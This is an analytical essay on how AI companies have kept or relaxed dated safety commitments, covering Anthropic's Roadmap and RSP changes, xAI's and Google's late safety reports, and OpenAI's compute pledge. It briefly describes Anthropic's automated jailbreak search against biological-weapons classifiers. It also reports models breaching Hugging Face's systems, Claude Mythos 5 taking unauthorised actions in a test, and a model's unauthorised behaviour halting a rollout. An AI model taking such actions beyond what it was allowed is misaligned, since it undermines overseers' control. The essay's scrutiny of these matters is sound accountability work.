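The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes other problems with the training data, drawn from a Claude model's review of Anthropic's risk assessment for its August 2026 Risk Report. According to the review, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. These failures do not contradict the clean result of the data check, which looked for serious conflicts with the Constitution. They matter for the rest of the goal, though, because a model trained on a test may pass it without having the quality the test is meant to measure.

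Anthropic reported success with its interpretability work but fell short on testing its alignment arguments. This is surprising because in February it had been less confident about interpretability, and the testing seems to belong to the part it was surer of. It had acknowledged at the time that it had done only limited exercises of this kind and needed to do more.

Anthropic also reported that it publishes results on adherence to the Constitution "for all assessed models". But the goal included assessing certain powerful internal models within a reasonable time after deployment, and Anthropic did not report in October whether it had assessed every model that qualified.

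The two research projects were due on September 30 and the Constitution goal on October 1, but Anthropic made no log entries between July 29 and October 19. The Roadmap therefore showed no results for any of the three targets for more than two weeks after their deadlines.

### Automated red-teaming

Anthropic met its red-teaming goal on October 6, 87 days early, although it had been only moderately confident in February that it would. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the results with human submissions to the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The comparisons covered eight bounty questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

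This is the most specific evidence that Anthropic gives for any completed goal, and the margin is large. If the figures are right, the company can test a new classifier in two days instead of waiting for a bounty to run its course. Some questions remain about how well the comparison fits the original test:

- The February goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones.
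- Anthropic set out to match the collective abilities of all the participants, and then compared its system with the best submission in each pairing. If participants had found ten different weaknesses and the system only the most serious one, the system could win the comparison and still miss nine.
- The 24 results are not independent, because the same eight questions appear three times. A jailbreak that works on one generation of classifier may also work on the next, so the evidence is weaker than 24 separate tests would provide.

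The log entry also leaves out who scored the submissions, and whether the system or its builders had seen the successful human attempts beforehand. Seeing those attempts first would make the task much easier. Anthropic plans to publish a more detailed account, which could settle these points.

### Two completion rates

By October 1, six targets had fallen due: four of the original eight goals and the two research projects that followed the first of those goals. The completion rate depends on whether the targets are judged by Anthropic's own labels or by their first published wording and dates.

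| Target | Anthropic's label | Met as first worded, by the original date? |
|---|---|---|
| Begin security research projects | Completed | Yes, give or take a day |
| Data retention report | Completed | Yes |
| Policy proposals | Completed | Yes, if proposals written mainly for the US count as global |
| Secure environment, Phase 1 | Completed | No, 138 days late |
| Provable inference prototype | Completed | Yes, if the prototype's "high assurance" is close enough to proof |
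| Claude's Constitution | Retired | No |
| **Completion rate** | **5 of 6 (83%)** | **4 of 6 (67%)** |

The two methods give different results only because of Phase 1 of the secure-environment project. Anthropic labels it as completed on September 30, the revised deadline, but the second method counts it as late because it was first due on May 15. Both methods count the Constitution goal as a miss.

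Other choices change the result more. Dropping the retired goal because it no longer exists gives five out of five. Counting only the original eight goals excludes the Phase 1 target, which Anthropic set in April, and gives three out of four by either method. A reader who settled every doubt in the table against Anthropic would accept only the data retention report, or one in six. That would be too harsh, because a possible delay of one day is almost no evidence of whether a company keeps its word.

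Both rates exclude the early red-teaming result. Including it would raise them to six out of seven and five out of seven, but would also bias them upwards, because a goal that Anthropic met early would count as a success immediately, while a goal it was likely to miss could not count as a failure until the deadline passed.

The 67% rate is the more useful figure for deciding how far to rely on a newly published date, because it includes the effect of later extensions. It is still a weak guide to the goals due in 2027. There were only six targets, so judging one of them differently would change the rate by 17 percentage points. The targets also varied in difficulty, and two of the four successes were first steps that Anthropic was highly confident of taking. The rate also doesn't measure how ambitious the targets were, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that even the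 ambitious goals did not seem ambitious.

The stricter rate uses the original wording and dates, but it also depends mostly on facts that only Anthropic can supply. Outsiders can fully examine only one of the six results, the policy framework. For the Constitution goal, they can read the public text, the system cards and the Risk Reports, but not the training data or the internal versions of the Constitution. They cannot access the data retention report or either prototype.

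Redactions can also hide relevant evidence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic removed an entire incident from the public version of its August Risk Report. The Claude model that reviewed the assessment described the incident as among the most informative about alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version.

METR (2026) reviewed the automated research and development section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, published its conclusions, and described how it carried out the review. Anthropic cites no comparable outside review in its log for any of the Roadmap goals it has declared complete.

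## How well have other developers kept promises that had a date?

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's delays in its log, but to judge other developers they have had to compare drafts, release dates and statements to journalists. Four cases from 2023 to 2025 show how much the outcomes vary.

| Promise | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: an updated version of its draft safety framework | May 10, 2025 | Published August 20, 2025 | 102 days |
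| Google: a safety report on each major new model | No stated date | Gemini 2.5 Pro released in late March 2025, report in mid-April | About three weeks after release |
| Google DeepMind: full implementation of its first safety framework | "Early 2025" | DeepMind reported in February 2025 that it had implemented the framework | None, by its own account |
| OpenAI: 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for alignment research | Spread over four years, to July 2027 | OpenAI dissolved the team doing the research in May 2024 | Not yet due |

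### xAI's safety framework

xAI, which develops the Grok models, was one of the Seoul signatories. On February 10, 2025, the day their frameworks fell due, xAI (2025) published a draft. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and its thresholds were placeholders. For a test of practical virology skills, for example, the threshold was "X%", with 15% as a possible value. xAI intended to set the real numbers in a future version, and planned to release an updated version "within three months".

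xAI's deadline was May 10, three months after February 10. The day passed without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels, according to the news report *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, credits a watchdog group with pointing out the missed deadline.

The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated August 20, which makes it 102 days late. A copy of the draft that xAI (2025) dated February 20 has the same three-month plan, and counting from that date makes the framework 92 days late. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher puts the delay at six months, which fits the Seoul deadline. That figure is defensible because the Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds and the February draft didn't set any.

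During the delay, in July 2025, xAI released a major model, Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that it came out without a system card, or safety report. xAI did not answer her questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. If xAI had finished the framework in May, it would have had a published standard for this release.

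xAI mentions neither the draft nor the missed date in the introduction to its August framework.

The August version was also thinner than the draft in one respect. The draft had example thresholds for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and for several measures of honesty and similar traits. In August, xAI set only two numerical limits for deploying a model:

- it had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry;
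- it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

xAI planned to add more thresholds but gave no date. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic argued that MASK reveals little about whether a model would pursue goals of its own, and that a 50% limit would be far too lenient even if it did. xAI had not replied when the critic republished the article a week later.

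The same critic noticed that xAI edited Grok 4's model card (another name for a system card) on August 21 or 22. The company removed the references to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but left the "last updated" date at August 20. A company's date stamp is therefore weak evidence of when it wrote a text, unless someone has kept an earlier copy to check it against.

One week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK, well over the limit. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater for models that carry out tasks on their own.

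xAI has revised the document since. By December 31, 2025, xAI (2025) had renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and the version from xAI (2026) took effect on June 30, 2026. In its passages on loss of control and on accepting risks, xAI no longer gives the 50% limit and refers to "a set of benchmarks" and to risk tiers. But it now commits to some work at fixed intervals, including a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It undertakes to document the results, which is not the same as publishing them, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether an assessment took place on time.

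### Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described this in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

They relied mainly on Google's promise to the White House to produce a safety report for each major new model that went beyond the current state of the art. The reports were also supposed to cover risks to society, such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises later that year under a code of conduct from the G7 group of nations, and again in Seoul.

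The White House promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google called the model its most capable yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the company would struggle to argue that the model was not at the frontier.

The timing is less clear, because none of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote includes a deadline. Critics assumed that a report was due on the day of release, which is a sensible reading because a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using the model. But a company could publish a report months later and still claim to have kept the promise as written.

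On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The statement did not address whether government institutes in the UK or the US had tested the model. Google also told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. That explanation depends on the label "experimental", which a company can apply to a model the public is already using.

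Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Critics then accused it of being late rather than of breaking its promise. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, had already complained of lateness, saying that safety reports were not keeping pace with releases. OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after launching it.

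Google faced a related complaint in 2026. On February 12, it released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode in Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. Gallagher asked whether Google had published one, and a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

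A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model since the update. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days before its safety report appeared. The gap was shorter than in 2025, but it would have been harder to notice, because Google had pointed outsiders to an older model's evaluation.

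### Google DeepMind's date for its first framework

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. By its own account, the company was on time. On February 4, 2025, it published a revised version and reported that it had built the framework into how it evaluates frontier models such as Gemini 2.0.

This is weak evidence of punctuality, because DeepMind did not say what would count as full implementation. The deadline of "early 2025" was also vague enough that the company could have defended a date in April as easily as one in January. Outsiders can see that a framework exists, but not whether staff follow it when a launch is close.

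The framework had reached version 3.0 by the time METR compiled its list in December 2025. In July 2026 it was still unclear which body inside the company could stop a deployment independently of its executives, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A framework can be in use for years without settling this, so a target for "full implementation" would be more useful if it required the company to say which body has that power.

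### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort over that period.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to 20%, citing about six people familiar with the team. In response to Leike's criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it.

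The wording of OpenAI's pledge makes a breach hard to prove, although the case against the company looks strong. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it would have had to provide 20 units for alignment research by July 2027. At an even pace, the team would have used about 4 units in the ten months before it closed, which is far below 20% but still on schedule. Even less would have been enough if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the computing power in the later years.

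The pledge also becomes easier to keep as OpenAI grows, because the 20% refers to the computing power it had in 2023. If that has since increased twentyfold, the whole four-year pledge amounts to 1% of current capacity. OpenAI could meet it by July 2027 with a modest effort by other teams, if their work counts as alignment research.

OpenAI would have to disclose three figures to settle the matter: how much computing power it had secured in July 2023, how much it has used for alignment since, and what it counted as alignment use. The pledge sounded measurable because it specified a percentage, but OpenAI gave no absolute amount at the time, so nobody outside the company could measure it.

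### A score for the White House commitments

Individual cases can mislead because journalists and watchdogs choose which ones to write about. Systematic checks reduce this problem by applying the same criteria to every company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024.

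The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each scored 0 or 1. A company got a point for including its AI systems in a bug bounty program, for example, and another for having a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole group settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

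The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, but it signed only in July 2024, less than six months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir gets no points for this commitment in the text and full marks in the table. Either way, most companies scored zero. The next lowest score was for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments.

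These percentages measure public evidence of compliance. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves by December 31, 2024, and scored a company 0 on an indicator if they found no adequate document, so undisclosed actions didn't count. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence.

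This matters most for security, where companies have good reason not to publish details. A company that protected its weights very well but published nothing about how would score zero. Some disclosure is possible, though, because at least one company met each security indicator. The method can also score a company too highly, since a published description of a practice doesn't prove that staff follow it.

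Some companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta claimed to share information by publishing material about its models. It got no credit for that under information sharing, because the researchers required companies to share something beyond what they told the public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program but got no credit for it, because it did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

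The study records where the companies stood at the end of 2024. It does not measure lateness, because the commitments had no due dates. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments have them, for example a public report due after six months on what each company has done about each commitment.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments did have a due date. Shortly after it passed, The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog whose tracking Gallagher draws on, checked the sixteen original signatories. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the quality of each company's written policy and, where there was evidence, how well the company had carried it out. A company counted as having kept the commitment only if it had publicly fulfilled every component.

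Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, fell short on at least one component. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including those that had published on time. The grades therefore reflect both whether a company delivered and whether the result was any good, so readers cannot tell from a poor grade alone which was the problem.

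A cruder way to separate them is by whether a company ever published a framework. Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear on METR's list of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. This gives a delivery rate of 63%, though METR decides what belongs on the list, and being listed doesn't show that a company published on time.

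At least one of the six was still missing in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence until June 3, almost 16 months after the Seoul deadline. It found that Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and it recommended that Mistral publish "a full safety framework". Neither company has set a new date, which matters more than how many days late they are.

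### What the 2026 index measures

The institute's index of July 2026 is the latest large comparison of this kind. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company, graded each area from A to F and gave written reasons, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

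The index covers more than the quality of policies. For risk assessment, for example, the panel considers the tests that companies have run on their main models. But none of the 37 indicators measures whether a company met its deadlines. One concerns the Seoul commitments, and it is one of ten indicators for information sharing. A company's record of meeting deadlines could therefore have little effect on its grade.

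The panel did criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping another kind of promise, their earlier pledges to pause development.

The grades also depend on who the judges are and what companies tell them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Five companies answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That may explain a low mark for safeguards, but it does not explain the lack of a full framework.

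None of these checks is a register of dated promises.

| Check | Evidence | What it scores | Does it score lateness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Public evidence for 30 parts of the White House commitments | No; the commitments had no dates |
| The Midas Project | Published policies and evidence of their use, February 2025 | Fulfilment of the Seoul commitments, and quality | Partly; one deadline for all |
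| Stelling and colleagues | Twelve published safety frameworks | Content of the documents | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Public material and a company survey, to June 2026 | Policies and practices | No |

### Why a company that promises little can look punctual

Whether a delay breaks a promise depends on what the company agreed to. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model, and critics accused the company of breaking its commitments to the White House. xAI took longer, releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 and publishing the model card in August. But xAI had never signed the White House commitments, so its critics had to rely on the more general wording of the commitments made in Seoul.

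DeepSeek was not among the original Seoul signatories and did not sign the White House commitments, so it had no deadline to miss under either. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F, partly because it has no published safety framework. On a list of missed deadlines, DeepSeek would look better than xAI, even though xAI has written a framework.

Simple counts have the same problem. Suppose one company makes ten dated promises and keeps eight, a second makes one easy promise and keeps it, and a third makes none. Only the first has any failures. Percentages don't help much, because the first company scores 80%, the second scores 100%, and the third has no score. Yet the first company has delivered eight results that the public could ask about, and the second only one.

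Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with watermarking, which means marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can identify them. Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%. But eight of the 16 companies received full marks because they made no models that produce images or sound, and so had nothing to watermark. The other eight averaged 84%.

A fair comparison therefore has to account for how many promises each company made, how hard they were to keep, and which important risks it set no target for. Otherwise, companies look better for making vague promises. If xAI had left "within three months" out of its draft, it could have published the same framework on the same day in August without missing a deadline of its own.

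## In what ways can a commitment be relaxed, and when is an extension justified?

xAI missed a deadline because it had named one, but a company can also meet its deadline after reducing what it has to deliver. Moving a date is one of at least seven ways to relax a commitment, and Anthropic's published record has an example of each.

| Change | Effect | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Later date | The same result arrives later | Planning for the secure research environment moved from May 15 to September 30, 2026 |
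| Longer interval | Fewer checks or reports in the same period | Full model evaluations every six months instead of every three (October 2024) |
| Narrower scope | The rule covers fewer threats, models or people | A security standard no longer covers insiders with access to model weights (May 2025) |
| Changed trigger | The duty starts later or in fewer cases | A model's ability to replicate on its own leads to more testing, and no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically (October 2024) |
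| Weaker completion test | The company needs less evidence to claim success | Evaluations no longer have to establish a sixfold buffer below a dangerous threshold (October 2024) |
| Retirement | The promise ends before the company has fully kept it | Anthropic stops promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance (March 2025) |
| Conversion into a goal | A miss no longer has a set consequence | Recommendations and non-binding goals replace a rule to pause training (February 2026) |

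A reader who only compares dates will notice a moved deadline but miss most other changes to a commitment. Suppose a company promises to test its models against five threats by June 1. If it drops one threat and finishes testing for the other four on May 30, that reader will think it met its commitment two days early.

Some revisions tighten a policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Other revisions are hard to classify as tighter or looser. Until October 2024, Anthropic used tests specified in advance to decide whether a model was close to a dangerous threshold. It then switched to a written argument that the model was far enough away. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A good argument may well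 be better evidence than an outdated test, but the switch gives the company more discretion, because it now judges its own argument instead of relying on a test that a model can clearly fail.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should publish rough commitments early, then revise and improve them with experience, as they do with products, because mature research on AI risks could easily take decades. He expects such commitments to be poorly justified at first. He suggests that, instead of criticising this, critics could look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the open questions they list.

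If Karnofsky is right, a revision alone isn't a sign of bad faith, and readers have to look at the reason for it. A company may have learned that a rule was a poor way to reduce risk, or it may have found a good rule inconvenient. Three amendments to Anthropic's RSP show how hard it can be to tell these two reasons apart.

### October 2024: more time between evaluations

After finishing a round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush. It said the old policy had defined the interval ambiguously and that the extra three days had helped its staff with elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and doing it poorly can make a dangerous model look safe.

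This is a sensible reason for some extension, because a careful evaluation delivered slightly late is more useful than a misleading one delivered on time. But a three-day delay is little evidence that teams need another three months.

The drawback of a longer interval is that models can improve more between tests. A later version of the policy gives a rough idea of how much. Anthropic estimated that, from about 2018 to 2024, growth in computing power multiplied the effective resources behind leading models by 4.2 a year, and better algorithms multiplied them by a further 2.8, for a combined factor of about 12 a year. At that pace, a model's effective resources grow by a factor of about 1.9 in three months and 3.4 in six. The policy limits the danger from faster progress by requiring a full evaluation after a fourfold increase, regardless of the date.

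The new interval also allows more than six months between evaluations. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a full evaluation becomes due once six months of improvements have accumulated, and the company should "ideally" finish it within about a month. An evaluation that ended after seven months could therefore comply, and one that ended three days later would hardly be a breach.

The late evaluations were one of four shortfalls Anthropic disclosed at the time. It had also changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step. In one field, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer the policy called for. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It addressed the missing techniques by tracking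 such gaps from then on, and the other three shortfalls by changing the policy.

One objection to relaxing commitments is that a company can always comply if it rewrites the rules it breaks. This objection is weaker for the buffer, because Anthropic said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, and a rule that nobody can follow gives no protection. It is stronger for the interval. Anthropic chose to test less often in the hope of testing better, but it had missed the three-month limit by only three days and could probably have kept to it with more staff or an earlier start.

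### May 2025: a narrower security standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and requires a higher level for more dangerous models. ASL-3 has two parts, a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against the theft of model weights. To meet the Security Standard, Anthropic must be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees. The standard also covers state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic expected the Security Standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

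On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed the range of insiders the standard guards against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. Employees remained on the list of attackers, but the standard no longer covered those best placed to steal the weights.

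Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the full reasoning. For chemical and biological weapons, the company worried about many people using an unguarded model. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, which gets past safeguards across many requests, than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. For the automation of AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require stolen weights.

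The point about sabotage is reasonable, but the point about weapons is less convincing. The number of possible thieves matters less than the damage one could do. A single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy that Anthropic could never withdraw, whereas the company can often fix a jailbreak. To justify the exclusion, Anthropic would have to show that such a theft is very unlikely, and the small number of employees who could carry it out is only part of that case.

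The timing makes the change harder to judge. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to pause training of comparable or stronger models if it could not meet the Security Standard or find equally good interim measures. In an extreme case, it would have had to delete the weights. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic already met the broader standard in May. If it did, narrowing the standard made no difference to the launch, but if it didn't, the amendment removed a possible reason to stop. The same amendment would have been easier to trust a year earlier, when no launch could have depended on it.

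Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised another change that affected the same launch. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know in advance what the next level of danger looked like. By May 2025, it was no longer keeping this promise. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also included tests for warning signs, which the new policy lacked.

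Anthropic had disclosed the retirement, but it was easy to miss. In the policy document's changelog for March 31, 2025, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels. On its web page, Anthropic summarises the same revision but mentions only the replacement, a general promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Someone who read only the web page would have thought that Anthropic had added a commitment without dropping one.

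### February 2026: the end of the rule to pause

Version 3.0 of the RSP went further than earlier amendments by removing the rule to pause training when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

The difference is clearest for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Most of Anthropic's own plan is work that it also set as goals on the Roadmap, such as the security research projects. Anthropic could therefore achieve every goal without being able to make that argument, and the policy would not necessarily require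 it to stop.

It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

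These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Such a race seems likely, because Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

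Critics mostly attacked the new policy for departing from Anthropic's earlier message. Futurism wrote that the policy flagrantly contradicts the company's reason for existing. The Next Web included the weakened pledge in a timeline of events in which Anthropic's conduct seemed to conflict with its warnings about AI.

A more practical objection is that the old policy already had an exception. In version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Using the exception would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. In February 2026, Anthropic said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it could have kept the pause rule and used the exception if the situation arose.

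Anthropic could answer that a rule it expected to suspend would give the public false reassurance. Version 3.0 also keeps part of the old condition by requiring a Risk Report that relies on comparisons with competitors to describe the company's efforts to raise awareness and encourage regulation. But Anthropic previously had to identify a competitor's failure before relaxing its safeguards, whereas now it has to pause only if it finds evidence about its competitors that it may never get.

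Karnofsky's argument for learning by experience supports some of the changes in version 3.0, such as the move away from fixed lists of future controls, which Anthropic said had proved too rigid. The argument gives less support for dropping the commitment to pause, because Anthropic did that based on its view of the competition, not because it had learned that pausing fails to reduce the risk from its own models.

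In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Any AI company had the same freedom. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused development.

### Holding back the product

When safety work falls behind, a company can delay the product and leave the safety requirement as it is. Suppose a model is due for release in July, and its safeguards, due in June, slip to September. If the company releases the model in July, people will use it for two months without the safeguards. If the company delays the release to September too, the safeguards are just as late, but nobody uses the model without them.

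OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, after several of its models breached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Both pauses came after the incidents, so they could only limit further harm.

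On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached the public because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a model is expensive because the company has already paid to train it. It also does not remove every risk, since the company may still use the model internally.

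Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from release between February and June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, notes that he did not give this account until months later.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced further delays, but news reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's public release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, described a six-week delay to training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* led with a pause on releases and reported the training delay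 separately.

All three were describing the same essay. Amodei's statements in it, as the reports quote and summarise them, concern three separate decisions.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What has to improve | Main danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of model weights, and alignment | A more capable model that thieves could steal or that behaves badly |
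| General release of new frontier models | Until the classifiers are good enough | Classifiers that detect misuse | Misuse by customers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No period given | Testing, monitoring and controls | Harm caused inside the company |

The six-week delay therefore applies to pretraining. A reader of CyberScoop might expect Anthropic to release the delayed model in January, when the company may have only just begun to train it. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes the two decisions and adds that smaller-scale research would continue during the training delay.

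The distinction also matters for safety, because delaying pretraining does nothing about the misuse of models customers already have, and holding back a release does little to stop an attacker from stealing the weights or a model from causing harm while staff are using it. Amodei describes the limit on internal use in the past tense in the passage CyberScoop quotes, so the limit may already have ended.

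Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay of pretraining. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These details suggest that the company was using the delay for safety work, although they all come from Anthropic.

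Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. The critic adds that the company kept releasing new products on schedule, including two models ten days before its shares began trading on November 19.

Even the length of the delay is uncertain. A move from November to January could be as long as 13 weeks. In its filing for the share sale, which Tech Trenches dates to October 26, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes it as a delay of more than a month to the pretraining of a new frontier model, to protect its weights and intellectual property. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay, in which case investors knew about it before the November date had passed. If it was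 an earlier one, the total delay is longer than the essay suggests.

Tech Trenches does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It is harder to establish how much the delay hurt the company. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in such a close race, yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise does not show that investors thought the delay was harmless.

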